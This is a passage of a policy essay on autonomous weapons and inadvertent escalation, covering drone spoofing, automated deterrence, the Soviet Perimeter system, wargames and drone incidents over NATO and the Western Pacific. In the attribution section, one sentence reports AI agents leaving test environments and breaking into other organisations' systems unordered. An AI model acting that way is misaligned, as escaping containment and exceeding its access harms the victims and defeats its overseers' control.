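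Autonomous weapons make catalytic escalation easier in one respect, because a third party may need to deceive only a sensor. The eastern boats in the earlier example fire on any vessel that tracks them with radar for more than five seconds. Someone on a fishing boat near a western patrol could imitate the western radar with a transmitter and start the battle. The attacker would need to know the five-second rule, but could discover it by watching how the boats react.

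Hijacking a drone is harder but would be more convincing, since the weapon really would belong to the accused side. Leys cites an argument that software able to pick out the right targets in the confusion of battle will be too complex to be free of security flaws. Cutting the weapon's radio link would make it harder to hack, but then its owner could not recall it. Johnson, in *Artificial Intelligence*, notes that malware infected American MQ-1 and MQ-9 drones in the Middle East in 2011. This is evidence that outside code can get into such systems, though it falls well short of somebody taking control of one in flight.

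An attacker can also use its own unmarked drone instead of hacking. Johnson argues that munitions that can circle for a long time before attacking make it harder for the victim to detect an attack and trace who launched it. A drone built from commercial parts and launched near the rival's coast would leave investigators little evidence except where it came from.

People looking for a culprit may also assume that someone planned an attack when no one did. In 2026, AI companies disclosed that their agents had left test environments and broken into other organisations' systems without anyone ordering them to.

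### Why haste favours the wrong suspect

Leaders who must respond to an attack at once have little to go on except their existing suspicions, which in a crisis fall on the rival. Suppose a third party has staged an attack on an eastern ship, and eastern leaders begin 90% sure that the western government did it. Every hour, investigators find one new piece of evidence, such as a part number or a flight path, that is four times as likely if a third party was responsible as if the western government was. The leaders' confidence that the western government is guilty falls to 69% after one hour, 36% after two and 12% after three. If they retaliate whenever they are more than 60% sure, a decision made in the first two hours will lead them to attack the wrong country.

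Real evidence arrives less steadily, and a skilled attacker would plant clues that point to the rival. Johnson adds that leaders in a crisis tend to assume the worst and are less likely to check who is responsible. Governments that know about catalytic escalation may start out less certain, but a guilty rival can then blame hackers more easily. An autonomous weapon that returns fire within two seconds can use only the evidence its sensors collect in that time, and if it operates in a disputed strait, its designers will probably have programmed it to suspect the rival's nearest boat.

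## Deterring machines, and using machines to deter

A government that can't tell why a rival's boat rammed its ship may still try to prevent the next ramming with a threat. Deterrence is using a threat to stop someone from acting, and compellence is using one to make someone act, for example by withdrawing. Both are forms of coercion and normally rely on the opponent's fear. An autonomous weapon has no fear, so threats against it may achieve nothing. For the same reason, a government might make its own threats more convincing by letting such a weapon carry them out.

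### Threatening the machine or its owner

A threat can influence a machine only if its designers gave it a reason to avoid being hit. Suppose an eastern autonomous boat scores 10 points for reaching its patrol area and loses *c* points if someone sinks it. A western warship blocks the way, and the boat's software puts the chance of being sunk at 40% if it continues. Continuing is then worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × *c*

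on average, and turning back is worth nothing, so the boat turns back if *c* is above 15. If the designers set *c* at zero because the boat is cheap, no threat will make it turn. The western captain cannot see the value of *c*, and does not know whether a threat would raise the 40% estimate.

The eastern government has little to fear from losing an uncrewed boat. Suppose the patrol is worth 10 to eastern leaders and the boat costs 4. They will send it even if they are certain to lose it. To deter them, the western government has to threaten something they value more, such as the base that launched the boat. If losing the base would cost them 100, the threat works once they see more than a 6% chance that the western government would carry it out. That is a low probability, but attacking a base over an uncrewed patrol could start a war, so eastern leaders may doubt that the western government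 would do it.

Using machines instead of crews can also make a threat easier to believe. In one of Leys's scenarios, a Middle Eastern dictatorship attacks protesters, and the American president considers promising air strikes if it attacks a refugee camp. The regime's air defences could shoot down crewed jets and slower drones, but not stealthy autonomous aircraft, so it can no longer hope that fear of losing pilots will hold the president back. Leys thinks that enforcing such a red line might also make other American commitments more credible. The scenario depends on the regime being too weak to hit back, so it is of little use for predicting a dispute with China.

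### Rules that make a weapon withdraw

An owner can program a boat to respond to threats without giving it anything like fear. The software could make it leave when a warship sends a warning on an agreed radio frequency, or when hostile vessels nearby outnumber friendly ones by three to one. Such rules take effect within seconds, so they work even when people cannot intervene in time.

Opponents can exploit these rules, however. A navy that knew the warning rule could clear the strait by radioing warnings. If the owner kept the rule secret, a western captain would not know that a warning was enough and might shoot instead. The rule about numbers would also lead each navy to send more boats to avoid being outnumbered, which would put more weapons within range of each other before any dispute began. The warning rule is safer, particularly if the boat moves back only two kilometres and waits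 for a person to decide whether it should return. An enemy who abused the rule would then gain only a little time and space.

### When the owner cannot comply

A government can give in to a demand to withdraw its weapons only if it can reach them in time. Suppose the eastern navy has ten armed submersibles at sea, and each comes up to collect messages every 12 hours, at a different time. The western government threatens to sink an eastern frigate unless they all stop patrolling within six hours. The eastern government agrees at once and sends the order. Each submersible has a 50% chance of receiving it before the deadline, so the chance that all ten do is about 0.1%. If the western government then sank the frigate, it would be punishing the eastern government for patrols that the eastern government had tried to stop.

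A 12-hour deadline would solve the problem, but the western government doesn't know the schedule. The eastern government has a reason not to reveal it, since western forces would then know when the submersibles were easiest to find.

In Leys's ceasefire scenario, American submersibles that nobody can contact sink a Chinese cruiser, which shows the same weakness after a war. But Leys also cites Jeremy Straub, who described a swarm that nobody can recall as a deterrent similar to nuclear weapons. An enemy who knows that nobody can recall the swarm has a strong reason not to provoke its owner.

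### Throwing away the steering wheel

Strategists explain this advantage with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can win, because only the other driver can then prevent a crash. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, apply this idea, which goes back to Schelling, to automated nuclear threats.

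The same game can describe two navies that both claim part of the strait. In this invented example, the first number in each cell is the eastern government's result and the second is the western government's.

| | West withdraws | West stays |
|---|---|---|
| **East withdraws** | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| **East stays** | 10, −10 | −100, −100 |

Let *p* be the chance, in the eyes of western leaders, that the eastern navy will stay. Staying is better for them only if

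10 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p* > −10 × *p*,

which means that *p* must be below 10%. Eastern leaders can announce that they will stay, but western leaders may not believe them. If both navies stayed, the eastern government would do better to withdraw and lose 10 than to fight and lose 100.

Now suppose the eastern government programs its boats to fire on any western vessel in the strait after noon and then cuts their radio links. If western leaders believe it has done this, *p* is close to 100% and they withdraw. The eastern government gains 10 because it can no longer change its mind.

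This works only if western leaders know about the instruction and believe it, although in the example just over 10% confidence is enough. They also need time to act. If they learn of the instruction at 11:30 and their ships need an hour to leave, the instruction will cause the battle it was meant to prevent.

Both governments may also commit themselves. Suppose each plans to do so at a random moment in a week-long crisis, unless it first learns that the other already has. The chance that both will commit and neither can withdraw is about 27% if the news takes a day to arrive and about 1% if it takes an hour. A government that wants to win therefore has to commit early and publicly, and its rival has the same reason to hurry.

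### The Soviet Perimeter system

In 1960 Herman Kahn described a "Doomsday Machine", a computer linked to enough nuclear bombs to destroy the Earth, which would set them off by itself if the United States were attacked. According to Air Force Magazine's *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), he invented it to ridicule the common belief that any nuclear war would be automatic and total. Stanley Kubrick borrowed the idea for his 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the machine fails to deter anyone because the Soviet government hasn't announced it.

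The Soviet Union did build something similar, called Perimeter or the Dead Hand, which the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair (1993) described in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*. In a crisis, the Soviet general staff would send a message that activated a special radio station. If the station's equipment then lost contact with the general staff and detected nuclear explosions nearby, it would produce a launch order. Rockets carrying transmitters would fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes and send the order directly to the nuclear missiles, without any action by local crews. Blair wrote that a small team at the station had to carry out some mechanical procedures but that everything else was automatic.

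Soviet insiders disagreed about the trigger. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, told an American interviewer in December 1992 that a combination of light, radioactivity and air pressure would set it off, without anyone pushing a button. Nine months later Viktor Surikov, who had led the design of the automatic trigger, told the same interviewer that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev had rejected it on Korobushin's advice and that it never became reality. Both interviews appear in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995). The journalist David Hoffman, quoted in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, wrote that duty officers in an underground bunker could launch the rockets if the conditions were met.

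Surikov's account is probably the best evidence against full automation, because a designer has little reason to claim falsely that his own work was rejected. Blair's main example, a test on 13 November 1984, showed that a rocket could relay a launch order to a distant missile, but not that a machine would have decided to send one. The team Blair describes and the duty officers Hoffman describes may be the same people, in which case the dispute is about whether they could refuse.

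Whoever had the final say, Perimeter was a poor example of commitment because Moscow kept it secret, so it could not frighten Washington into giving way. Blair says its purpose was to stop a sudden strike from paralysing the Soviet arsenal. It may also have made Soviet leaders more willing to wait during an alarm, since their forces could retaliate even if an attack killed them. But Korobushin said it would be switched on only during a crisis, and Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch would be higher then.

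### A doomsday device for Korea

Leys considers a conventional version of the machine, in which the US Congress wants to replace the American soldiers on the border between North and South Korea with robotic sentries and the South Korean government objects. The soldiers are too few to stop an invasion, but their deaths would put great pressure on an American president to fight. Strategists call such a force a tripwire. Losing robots would not create this pressure, so the South Korean government might have less trust in the American promise to defend it and perhaps build its own nuclear weapons.

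One remedy would be to keep the soldiers there alongside the robots. Another, which Leys calls a doomsday device, would be to program American weapons in the area to strike North Korea if enough of its troops crossed the border. To make the promise believable, the weapons would cut off contact with American commanders once triggered. Leys warns that a computer fault or a large military exercise might set them off and start a war that nobody wanted.

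A rough calculation shows how reliable the device would have to be. Suppose the chance of an invasion is 1% a year without it and 0.4% with it. The device makes war less likely only if the chance of a false trigger is below 0.6% a year, or about one every 167 years. By the rule of three, engineers would need about 500 years of operation without a false trigger to be 95% confident that the rate is that low. They could simulate those years, but the result would depend on how well they had anticipated North Korean exercises.

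The device's commitment would also be hard to verify. Everyone can see a driver throw a steering wheel out of a car window, but nobody outside the American command could check that the weapons had no hidden override, or that a later software update had not added one. Hardware gives better evidence, since a drone without an antenna, like those that attacked Zaporizhzhia, cannot receive an order to return, though its owner can still decide not to launch it. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* also warns that hackers could sabotage even perfectly predictable nuclear command computers. If North Korean hackers secretly disabled the device, Washington would go on relying on a threat that Pyongyang knew was empty.

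### Do automated threats work?

Schwartz and Horowitz tested automated threats on 800 members of the British public in 2023, about 1,060 more in early 2024, and 117 members of parliament in October 2024. Participants imagined that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Putin had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. They then read an explicit threat from Putin to respond with at least one nuclear weapon. In one version he would make the final decision to launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. The members of parliament read both versions.

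In the first experiment, participants thought nuclear use was about 12 percentage points more likely when the threat was automated. When it was automated, 20% strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 11% when he kept control. The second experiment left out a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

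The members of parliament put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both cases, yet support for crossing the line was about 9 points lower when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, or thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

Another result weakens the case for automated threats. In the first experiment, automation raised by about 13 percentage points the perceived chance that a launch would happen by mistake even if NATO obeyed. A threat gives its target a reason to obey only if obeying makes punishment less likely, and here automation raised the perceived risk by about the same amount whether or not NATO obeyed. The members of parliament put the chance of a mistaken launch by the automated system at 28%, so obeying would have lowered their estimate of the risk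 by only 11 points. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that fear of an accident might still make people back down. Convincing the other side that the system is on is the hardest part of making a real automated threat, but participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed this.

### Why states keep their options open

The political scientist Dan Reiter doubts that governments want this kind of commitment. In the *Introduction* to his book *Untied Hands*, Reiter (2025) argues that leaders avoid tying their hands because they want to be able to stay out of "the wrong war". He finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 has flexible language that lets a member stay out of a war. Governments prefer to show resolve by sinking costs, which leaves them free to back down later. In the chapter *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls*, he concludes that no state has given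 a computer the power to start a war, and that Perimeter was no exception. In his view, governments avoid some commitment devices because those devices might work.

Horowitz notes that France and Britain, like the United States and China, have said they will keep AI out of key decisions about nuclear weapons, which fits his argument. The temptation that Schwartz and Horowitz measured has apparently not changed these governments' stated policies.

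Reiter's book also challenges the flash war argument more broadly. He finds that wars have almost never started through inadvertent escalation since 1945, and attributes part of the change to better aerial reconnaissance and electronic communications. Those help leaders who have time to look at a photograph or make a call, but would help much less in an exchange lasting seconds.

His evidence also concerns governments that might bind themselves on purpose, but a government can lose control of its weapons for more ordinary reasons. An enemy may jam its radio links, or missiles may arrive too fast for a crew to assess them. Leaders who would never let a computer start a war may still approve a patrol boat that returns fire by itself, because they do not see that as a decision about war.

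## Drone losses and drone incidents so far

Past drone incidents partly test step 4 of the argument, the move from a clash between machines to a war. States have been shooting down each other's drones for years, and since 2025 drones from the war in Ukraine have repeatedly entered NATO countries, but no wider war has followed. These incidents are good evidence of how leaders respond to losing a machine, but not of how machines would respond to each other, because people steered most of the drones or set their routes in advance.

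### Why a lost drone provokes less

When an enemy shoots down a drone, the government that sent it loses a machine, without the dead or captured airmen and public desire for revenge that can follow the loss of a crewed aircraft. The government may even be able to keep the loss quiet, because the enemy has no captured pilot to show on television.

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, calls this effect "remote-controlled restraint" in *Wargame of Drones* (2022) and gives two reasons for it. Leaders see less need to weaken an enemy that has destroyed only equipment, and they are less angry, which makes them less willing to take risks. The lower price of drones seems to matter less. A Predator drone costs about $4 million and a comparable crewed aircraft $17 million, but leaders have also held back after losing drones that cost far more than either.

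In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. But deaths don't always lead to retaliation. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed 31 people, the United States sent a large force to the region but did not attack.

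### Lin-Greenberg's wargames

Lin-Greenberg tested the idea by having seven teams play the same crisis game. The 28 players had military experience, and each team of three to five acted as American planners at an air operations centre. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, an American ally, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died. Each team had 30 minutes to write a plan for its commander.

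All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike, but none of the four that lost a drone did. One drone team moved later flights further from the border. Another planned to escort them with fighters and threatened to strike if Katunia attacked again. Players on the drone teams joked about sending Katunia a bill, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." Still, several feared that doing nothing would invite more attacks. The teams that lost a crew were angrier, and two of them sent forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

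Seven games are a small sample. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have struck anyway, the chance that these would be exactly the three teams with a dead crew is 1 in 35, or about 3%. However, one of those three planned to attack only Katunian forces that got in the way of its recovery mission. If that does not count as retaliation, the chance rises to 1 in 7.

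A survey of 158 American military officers also supports this result. The officers read a similar story and picked one of five responses, from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone than when it was crewed, even if the pilot survived. Deaths alone therefore do not explain the difference.

The players and officers were all on the American side, and none was an elected leader. There was no opposing team, so Lin-Greenberg did not have to judge who had won. The games measured how strongly one side responds to a first attack, which is *a* in the earlier loop-gain model, and ended before Katunia could respond.

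### Iran's shootdown of a Global Hawk, 2019

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an RQ-4 Global Hawk, a US Navy surveillance drone worth about $130 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. Washington said the drone had stayed in international airspace, and Tehran said it had entered Iranian airspace. President Trump approved strikes on Iranian radars and missile batteries, then called them off. He said afterwards that he had asked how many people would die, heard an estimate of 150, and decided this was out of proportion to the loss of a drone. He also said that a crew on board would have made "a big, big difference". According to Lin-Greenberg, the United States launched a cyberattack instead.

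Iran seems to have reasoned similarly. An Iranian commander said an American patrol aircraft with about 35 people aboard had been flying nearby and his forces had chosen not to hit it.

The World (2022) says a broader war was avoided because the Global Hawk was a drone. That is probably right, but Trump had already approved the strikes and, by his own account, stopped them ten minutes before they were due. Six months later a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States blamed an Iranian-backed militia and bombed it. The militia's supporters then stormed the grounds of the American embassy in Baghdad, and within days an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, one of Iran's most powerful generals. Trump was still president and Iran was still the adversary, but the contractor's death was not the only difference from June, because the embassy attack also influenced the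 decision to kill Soleimani.

### The collision over the Black Sea, 2023

On 14 March 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper, a large surveillance and attack drone, in international airspace over the Black Sea. According to the US military, the jets flew close to the drone for 30 to 40 minutes and dumped fuel on it, and then one struck its propeller. The American operators had to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied that its aircraft had touched the drone.

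The American defence secretary and the country's top general telephoned their Russian counterparts the next day, and the Pentagon published video from the drone's camera. The United States did not retaliate, and it later moved its drone flights further from Crimea, so Russia gained something with few consequences. Less than six months earlier, a Russian pilot had fired at the crewed British RC-135 in the same region, and a hit would have killed many NATO airmen. There was also time for the calls after the Reaper's loss, because the drone could not respond to the jets by itself and nobody had to make a decision in seconds.

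### Drones over NATO countries

On the night of 9 September 2025, Russian drones began flying into Poland, and the incursion lasted more than seven hours. Polish officials at first counted 19 drones, and prosecutors later counted more than 30. NATO aircraft shot down at most four, the first time since the 2022 invasion of Ukraine that a NATO country had fired on Russian drones in its airspace. The prosecutors found no explosives in the wreckage and described the drones as decoys. A stray missile from a Polish F-16 caused the worst damage, smashing the roof of a house without exploding.

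Poland said Russia had sent the drones on purpose, but Russia denied it. Belarus had warned Poland that stray drones were coming and blamed electronic jamming. Poland responded to the incursion of more than 30 drones by calling for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which any member can do if it feels threatened. Two days after the incursion, NATO launched Operation Eastern Sentry to strengthen air defence along its eastern border. Estonia also invoked Article 4 that month, after three crewed Russian MiG-31 fighters spent 12 minutes in its airspace.

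Ukrainian drones have strayed too, often because of Russian jamming. On 7 May 2026 drones hit an oil storage site in Latvia and damaged four empty tanks. The incident contributed to a political crisis in which the prime minister resigned. On 19 May a Romanian F-16 shot down a Ukrainian drone over Estonia, and Ukraine's defence minister apologised. Another drone carrying explosives blew up in Lithuania on 18 October. According to Vigil Consilium's *Is the pattern of entries into allied sovereign airspace changing* (2026), Lithuania identified it as Ukrainian, and Kyiv apologised and pointed to possible jamming. An apology from a friendly government settles the question of intent quickly, whereas few people in Lithuania would have believed one from Russia.

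The main incidents of 2026 that involved Russia, or may have, were more serious. Nerozzi's *Russian hybrid attacks ramp up across Europe* (2026) reports that the drone NATO jets shot down over Lithuania in September carried explosives. Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026) describes a failed interception one night in November.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Military response | Outcome |
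|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May | A Russian Shahed drone hit an apartment block in Galați, Romania, and injured two people | Romanian jets and a helicopter searched for it but lost sight of it | Romania and Russia each closed one of the other's consulates |
| 24–26 July | Russian drones entered Romanian airspace on three successive days | Romanian F-16s shot down one each day | Romania recalled its ambassador from Moscow |
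| 30 July | A Russian Kh-101 cruise missile hit a field in Poland, about 100 km from the Ukrainian border | An F-16 went to intercept it, but the missile vanished from radar | NATO members discussed it on 12 August |
| 15 September | A Russian drone entered Lithuania from Belarus | An Italian Typhoon shot it down | No armed retaliation |
| 10–11 November | A drone of unknown origin crossed Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia | One missile missed, and a technical fault ended the second attempt | The drone left for Russia |
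| 20 November | Three Kh-101 missiles fell in south-eastern Poland | A Swedish Gripen pilot had permission to fire at one but held back | NATO moved surveillance aircraft and began to discuss wider defences |

According to NATO (2026), members expressed solidarity with the affected countries at the August meeting. Accounts of these six incidents mention no deaths. On 8 September, one drone flew towards Chișinău, the Moldovan capital, as a plane carrying Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was taking off. Moldovan authorities later confirmed that the plane had been in danger. The claim that Zelensky was the target remains unproven.

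First reports of the November missile strikes on Poland described one of the objects as a drone, as in the headline of the Irish Times' *Nato jets scrambled after Russian missiles and drone hit Poland* (2026). Prosecutors later identified all three as Kh-101 missiles, according to h.ua's *Три ракети Х-101 впали в Польщі* (2026), a Ukrainian news digest. The digest adds that the Gripen pilot held fire because of bad weather and because he could not identify the target. The Irish Times article quotes the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, calling the strikes "an intentional provocation". Coverage collected in Semblen's *Three Russian missiles hit Poland; no-fly zone planned* includes a report that President Trump called them a "mistake".

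The Institute for the Study of War agreed with Tusk. According to NV's *Kremlin seeks to normalize attacks* (2026), it judged that Russia acted deliberately, to test NATO and deter support for Ukraine, and warned that NATO might tolerate more each time. If the institute is right, the danger is almost the opposite of a flash war, because leaders who get used to incidents are less likely to overreact to the next one. But Russia may then misjudge how much NATO will accept and set off an inadvertent escalation.

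These incidents also differ from the loss of the Global Hawk in who had to show restraint. In 2019 the drone's owner decided not to retaliate for the loss of a machine. In Poland and Romania, the country that the drone or missile had entered had to decide how to respond, and that decision depends on the harm on the ground. Romania closed a consulate over two injuries. If the drone had killed the 70 other people who escaped from the building, the absence of a pilot would have done little to ease tensions.

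### Strikes on Russia's bombers and radars

Ukraine has also used drones against forces that Russia would rely on in a nuclear war, which is much closer to what Posen warned about. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones hit an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia. Days later they attacked another near Orsk, more than 1,500 kilometres from Ukraine. Under Russia's nuclear policy at the time, an attack on sites that its nuclear forces need for retaliation could be grounds for using nuclear weapons. American officials told Kyiv they were worried, but Russia did not use a nuclear weapon.

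On 1 June 2025, Ukraine used small drones to strike parked bombers and other aircraft at four Russian air bases. Its agents had smuggled 117 drones into Russia and hidden them in trucks near air bases. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed about ten. Pilots steered the drones over Russian mobile phone networks, and Ukraine's security service said software took over when a drone lost its signal. A few days later, Russia launched a very large missile and drone attack on Ukrainian cities and called it a response.

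The strikes on Russia's nuclear-capable bombers are modest evidence that a nuclear power can absorb attacks on its nuclear forces without panicking. Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles, so it could still retaliate. It was also already bombing Ukraine most nights, so it had few ways to escalate short of using nuclear weapons. A state with a few dozen warheads, or one at peace, might have reacted differently to losing the same share of its bombers in a morning.

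### More incidents at lower risk

The main objection to taking comfort from this record is that governments take more chances when the risk is low. UNIDIR (2023) warned that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force by making it seem low-risk. Lin-Greenberg accepts much of this, and in a talk described in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution* he called it a moral hazard and expected more frequent but less intense conflicts. But in *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues that drone operations are less likely than crewed ones to grow into larger conflicts. He told MIT News that countries now use force in a wider range of situations but that "these confrontations are not necessarily escalating".

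The other side is tempted too, because a government that expects no retaliation has less reason to avoid shooting down a drone. Lin-Greenberg found this pattern in another wargame. So drones can increase the number of incidents both because their owners send more of them and because rivals shoot at more of them.

The earlier formula for rare faults, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, shows when this outweighs the lower risk of each drone incident. Here *p* is the chance that one incident starts a wider conflict. As an invented example, suppose *p* is 2% for a crewed incident and 0.2% for a drone incident.

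| Incidents in a year | Chance of a wider conflict that year |
|---|---|
| 2 crewed | 4.0% |
| 20 with drones | 3.9% |
| 40 with drones | 7.7% |
| 40 with drones and 2 crewed | 11.4% |

If each drone incident carries a tenth of the risk of a crewed one, replacing crewed patrols with drones lowers the total risk only if the number of incidents grows less than tenfold. Drones usually fly in addition to crewed patrols, in which case they can only add to the risk.

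It is hard to estimate how much more often drones enter NATO airspace than crewed aircraft do, and how the danger of each entry compares. By late September 2026 Vigil Consilium, a small analysis site, had confirmed 12 entries by crewed Russian aircraft since February 2022, about one every four or five months. Its count for uncrewed aircraft began in September 2025 and had reached 19, about one every three weeks. On those figures uncrewed entries are about seven times as frequent, so each would have to be at most about one-seventh as dangerous for their total risk to be no higher. The comparison is rough, because the site counts strictly and other lists include many more drones. Many of the drones were also bound for Ukraine and went off course, so no government had decided to send them into a NATO country in place of a pilot.

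Lin-Greenberg's experiments are too small to estimate the other factor, the risk per incident. None of the four drone games led to a strike, but with so few games the true strike rate could be as high as 53% (at 95% confidence). The games show that the risk per incident is lower with a drone, but not whether it is two times or fifty times lower. The record of real incidents is more reassuring, since drones have entered NATO countries dozens of times without an armed response against Russia, but it covers only a few years and one pair of opponents.

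### What carries over to autonomous weapons

Some of this evidence applies directly to flash wars. If two autonomous swarms destroyed each other at sea, nobody would have died, and leaders would have the same reasons for restraint as Trump had in 2019. Lin-Greenberg's results are the best available evidence against step 4 when a clash involves only machines.

They fit less well once drones can return fire on their own. Suppose the Global Hawk had flown with autonomous escorts that had orders to destroy any battery that fired on them. Iranian soldiers would have died within minutes of the first missile, before Trump could call off the strike, and Iran's leaders would have had to decide whether to avenge them. Trump didn't face that decision because the Global Hawk had no crew. Restraint after a drone loss depends on a person deciding that a machine is not worth a war. Software has no such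 restraint unless its designers build it in, for example by forbidding drones to fire on a crewed target in retaliation for the loss of an uncrewed one.

The size of the loss matters too. Lin-Greenberg's players lost one unarmed, ageing drone. He expects repeated losses to provoke stronger responses, especially from a state with a small fleet. A navy that lost 40 armed boats in a minute might also have lost its ability to defend a strait, and its commanders could reasonably fear what would come next. Responsibility may also be harder to settle when an AI system is involved. A person was flying the Su-27 that hit the Reaper, and the two governments could argue about what he had done. Experts in the research that Just Security describes were more willing to punish a rival for an AI system's error than for a human one.

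Some of the restraint over NATO countries also came from pilots. In September 2025 Romanian pilots followed a Russian drone for about 50 minutes and had permission to fire, but chose not to because the wreckage might have hurt people below. *Kh-101s, a helicopter, and drones* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Poland's military authorized shooting down a Russian drone but held fire when it turned east. Failures to stop drones create pressure to check less before firing. After cloud kept NATO pilots from seeing the drone that exploded in Lithuania in October, Lithuania opened talks with NATO about firing without visual confirmation. Such a rule would bring down more drones and make automated interception easier, but it would remove a check that can stop a pilot or an air defense battery from shooting down a crewed aircraft by mistake.

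## The Western Pacific and space as hard cases

The Western Pacific and space come closer to what the flash war argument describes than the case of the Russian drones that strayed into NATO countries. Those drones mostly flew set routes, and no NATO weapon engaged them at machine speed. China, Taiwan and the United States are all preparing to use autonomous weapons in the waters around Taiwan. In orbit, almost all spacecraft are uncrewed, and ground controllers are often out of contact with them.

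### Distances and travel times

The table gives approximate distances between the region's main flashpoints, with travel times at the weapon speeds used earlier. Kinmen is a Taiwanese island beside the Chinese city of Xiamen. Japan controls the uninhabited Senkaku Islands, which China claims as the Diaoyu. China and the Philippines both claim Scarborough Shoal.

| Route | Distance | Drone at 200 km/h | Cruise missile at 900 km/h | Missile at 1.7 km/s |
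|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiamen to Kinmen | 10 km | 3 min | 40 s | – |
| Taiwan Strait at its narrowest | 130 km | 39 min | 9 min | 76 s |
| Scarborough Shoal to Luzon, Philippines | 220 km | 66 min | 15 min | 2 min |
| Chinese coast to the Senkaku Islands | 330 km | 99 min | 22 min | 3 min |
| Chinese coast to the US air base on Okinawa | 650 km | 3 h 15 min | 43 min | 6 min |

Except at Kinmen, drones and cruise missiles take longer to fly these routes than the few minutes a drone takes to cross a front line in Ukraine. The fastest missiles would still reach even Okinawa within about six minutes. A longer range does not by itself shorten the warning. Japan test-fired an American Tomahawk cruise missile in July 2026, and the Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, August 7, 2026* (2026) gives its range as 1,600 kilometres, far enough to hit China from a destroyer near Japan.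 At 900 km/h, the missile would take an hour and 47 minutes to fly that far.

Ships and drones at sea are often much closer together than the coasts are, which leaves little time to react. In June 2026 a small American drone boat came within several hundred metres of a Chinese destroyer. A fast attack boat at 80 km/h would cover 500 metres in 23 seconds.

### What each side is building

The American plan for the Taiwan Strait is called "Hellscape". Admiral Samuel Paparo, who heads US forces in the region, said in 2024 that once a Chinese invasion fleet set out, the United States would fill the strait with thousands of uncrewed boats, submarines and aircraft to delay the fleet for about a month while other forces arrived.

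The drones for this were to come from Replicator, a Pentagon programme announced in 2023 that aimed to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025. It seems to have fielded only hundreds, according to The Washington Times (2025), though the exact number is secret. The Pentagon dissolved the programme in late 2025 and moved its work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which began with $225.9 million for 2026 (Defense One, *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*, 2026). The group leads work on larger single-use attack drones. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to buy and operate such systems across the armed forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives a target date of 1 October 2027 and notes that the command needs legislation.

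China has parked an estimated 200 or more old J-6 fighters, converted to drones, at six airfields near the Taiwan Strait, according to a Mitchell Institute report covered by Taipei Times (2026). They may add little to the danger of a flash war. Lague, for Reuters, quotes the report's expert J. Michael Dahm as saying that China would use them more like cruise missiles than like autonomous drones. CSIS's *Skirting the Shores* describes a more unusual craft, the Zhu Hai Yun, an 89-metre Chinese research ship that can navigate by itself and has close ties to the navy.

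Taiwan plans to buy more than 40,000 coastal attack drones and 100 small one-way attack boats in 2027, according to Focus Taiwan. It has also ordered 1,554 American Altius-700M munitions, which can reach ships in the middle of the Taiwan Strait or just off the Chinese coast, according to ISW's *China-Taiwan Update, August 28, 2026* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan working on autonomous drone swarms* reports that a separate project for Taiwan's coast guard has simulated two fleets of ten drones that coordinate and carry out missions without human intervention.

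Few of these announcements say whether a person will approve each attack, and there is a strong case that nobody will be able to. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues that the United States needs fully autonomous weapons to defend the island because jamming would make communication impossible. Scharre associated this pressure toward autonomy with attacking systems, and it would exist even if neither side cared about deciding faster.

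### Launchers on islands

Both sides would also hunt each other's missile launchers. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in September 2026 that American forces must assume autonomous systems will hunt and track them in real time (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*).

Suppose one side has 100 launchers and enemy drones destroy 5% of those remaining every hour. After six hours, 74 are left. If the government stopped firing for a day of talks while the drones kept hunting, it would have 29 left at the end, or 79 if the drones destroyed 1% an hour. The pressure to fire therefore depends heavily on how well drones can find launchers. Horowitz doubts drones could find enough launchers to disarm a nuclear power, and China has a large interior to hide them in. Launchers on a small Japanese or Taiwanese island have few roads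 and nowhere to retreat, so his doubts are less reassuring there.

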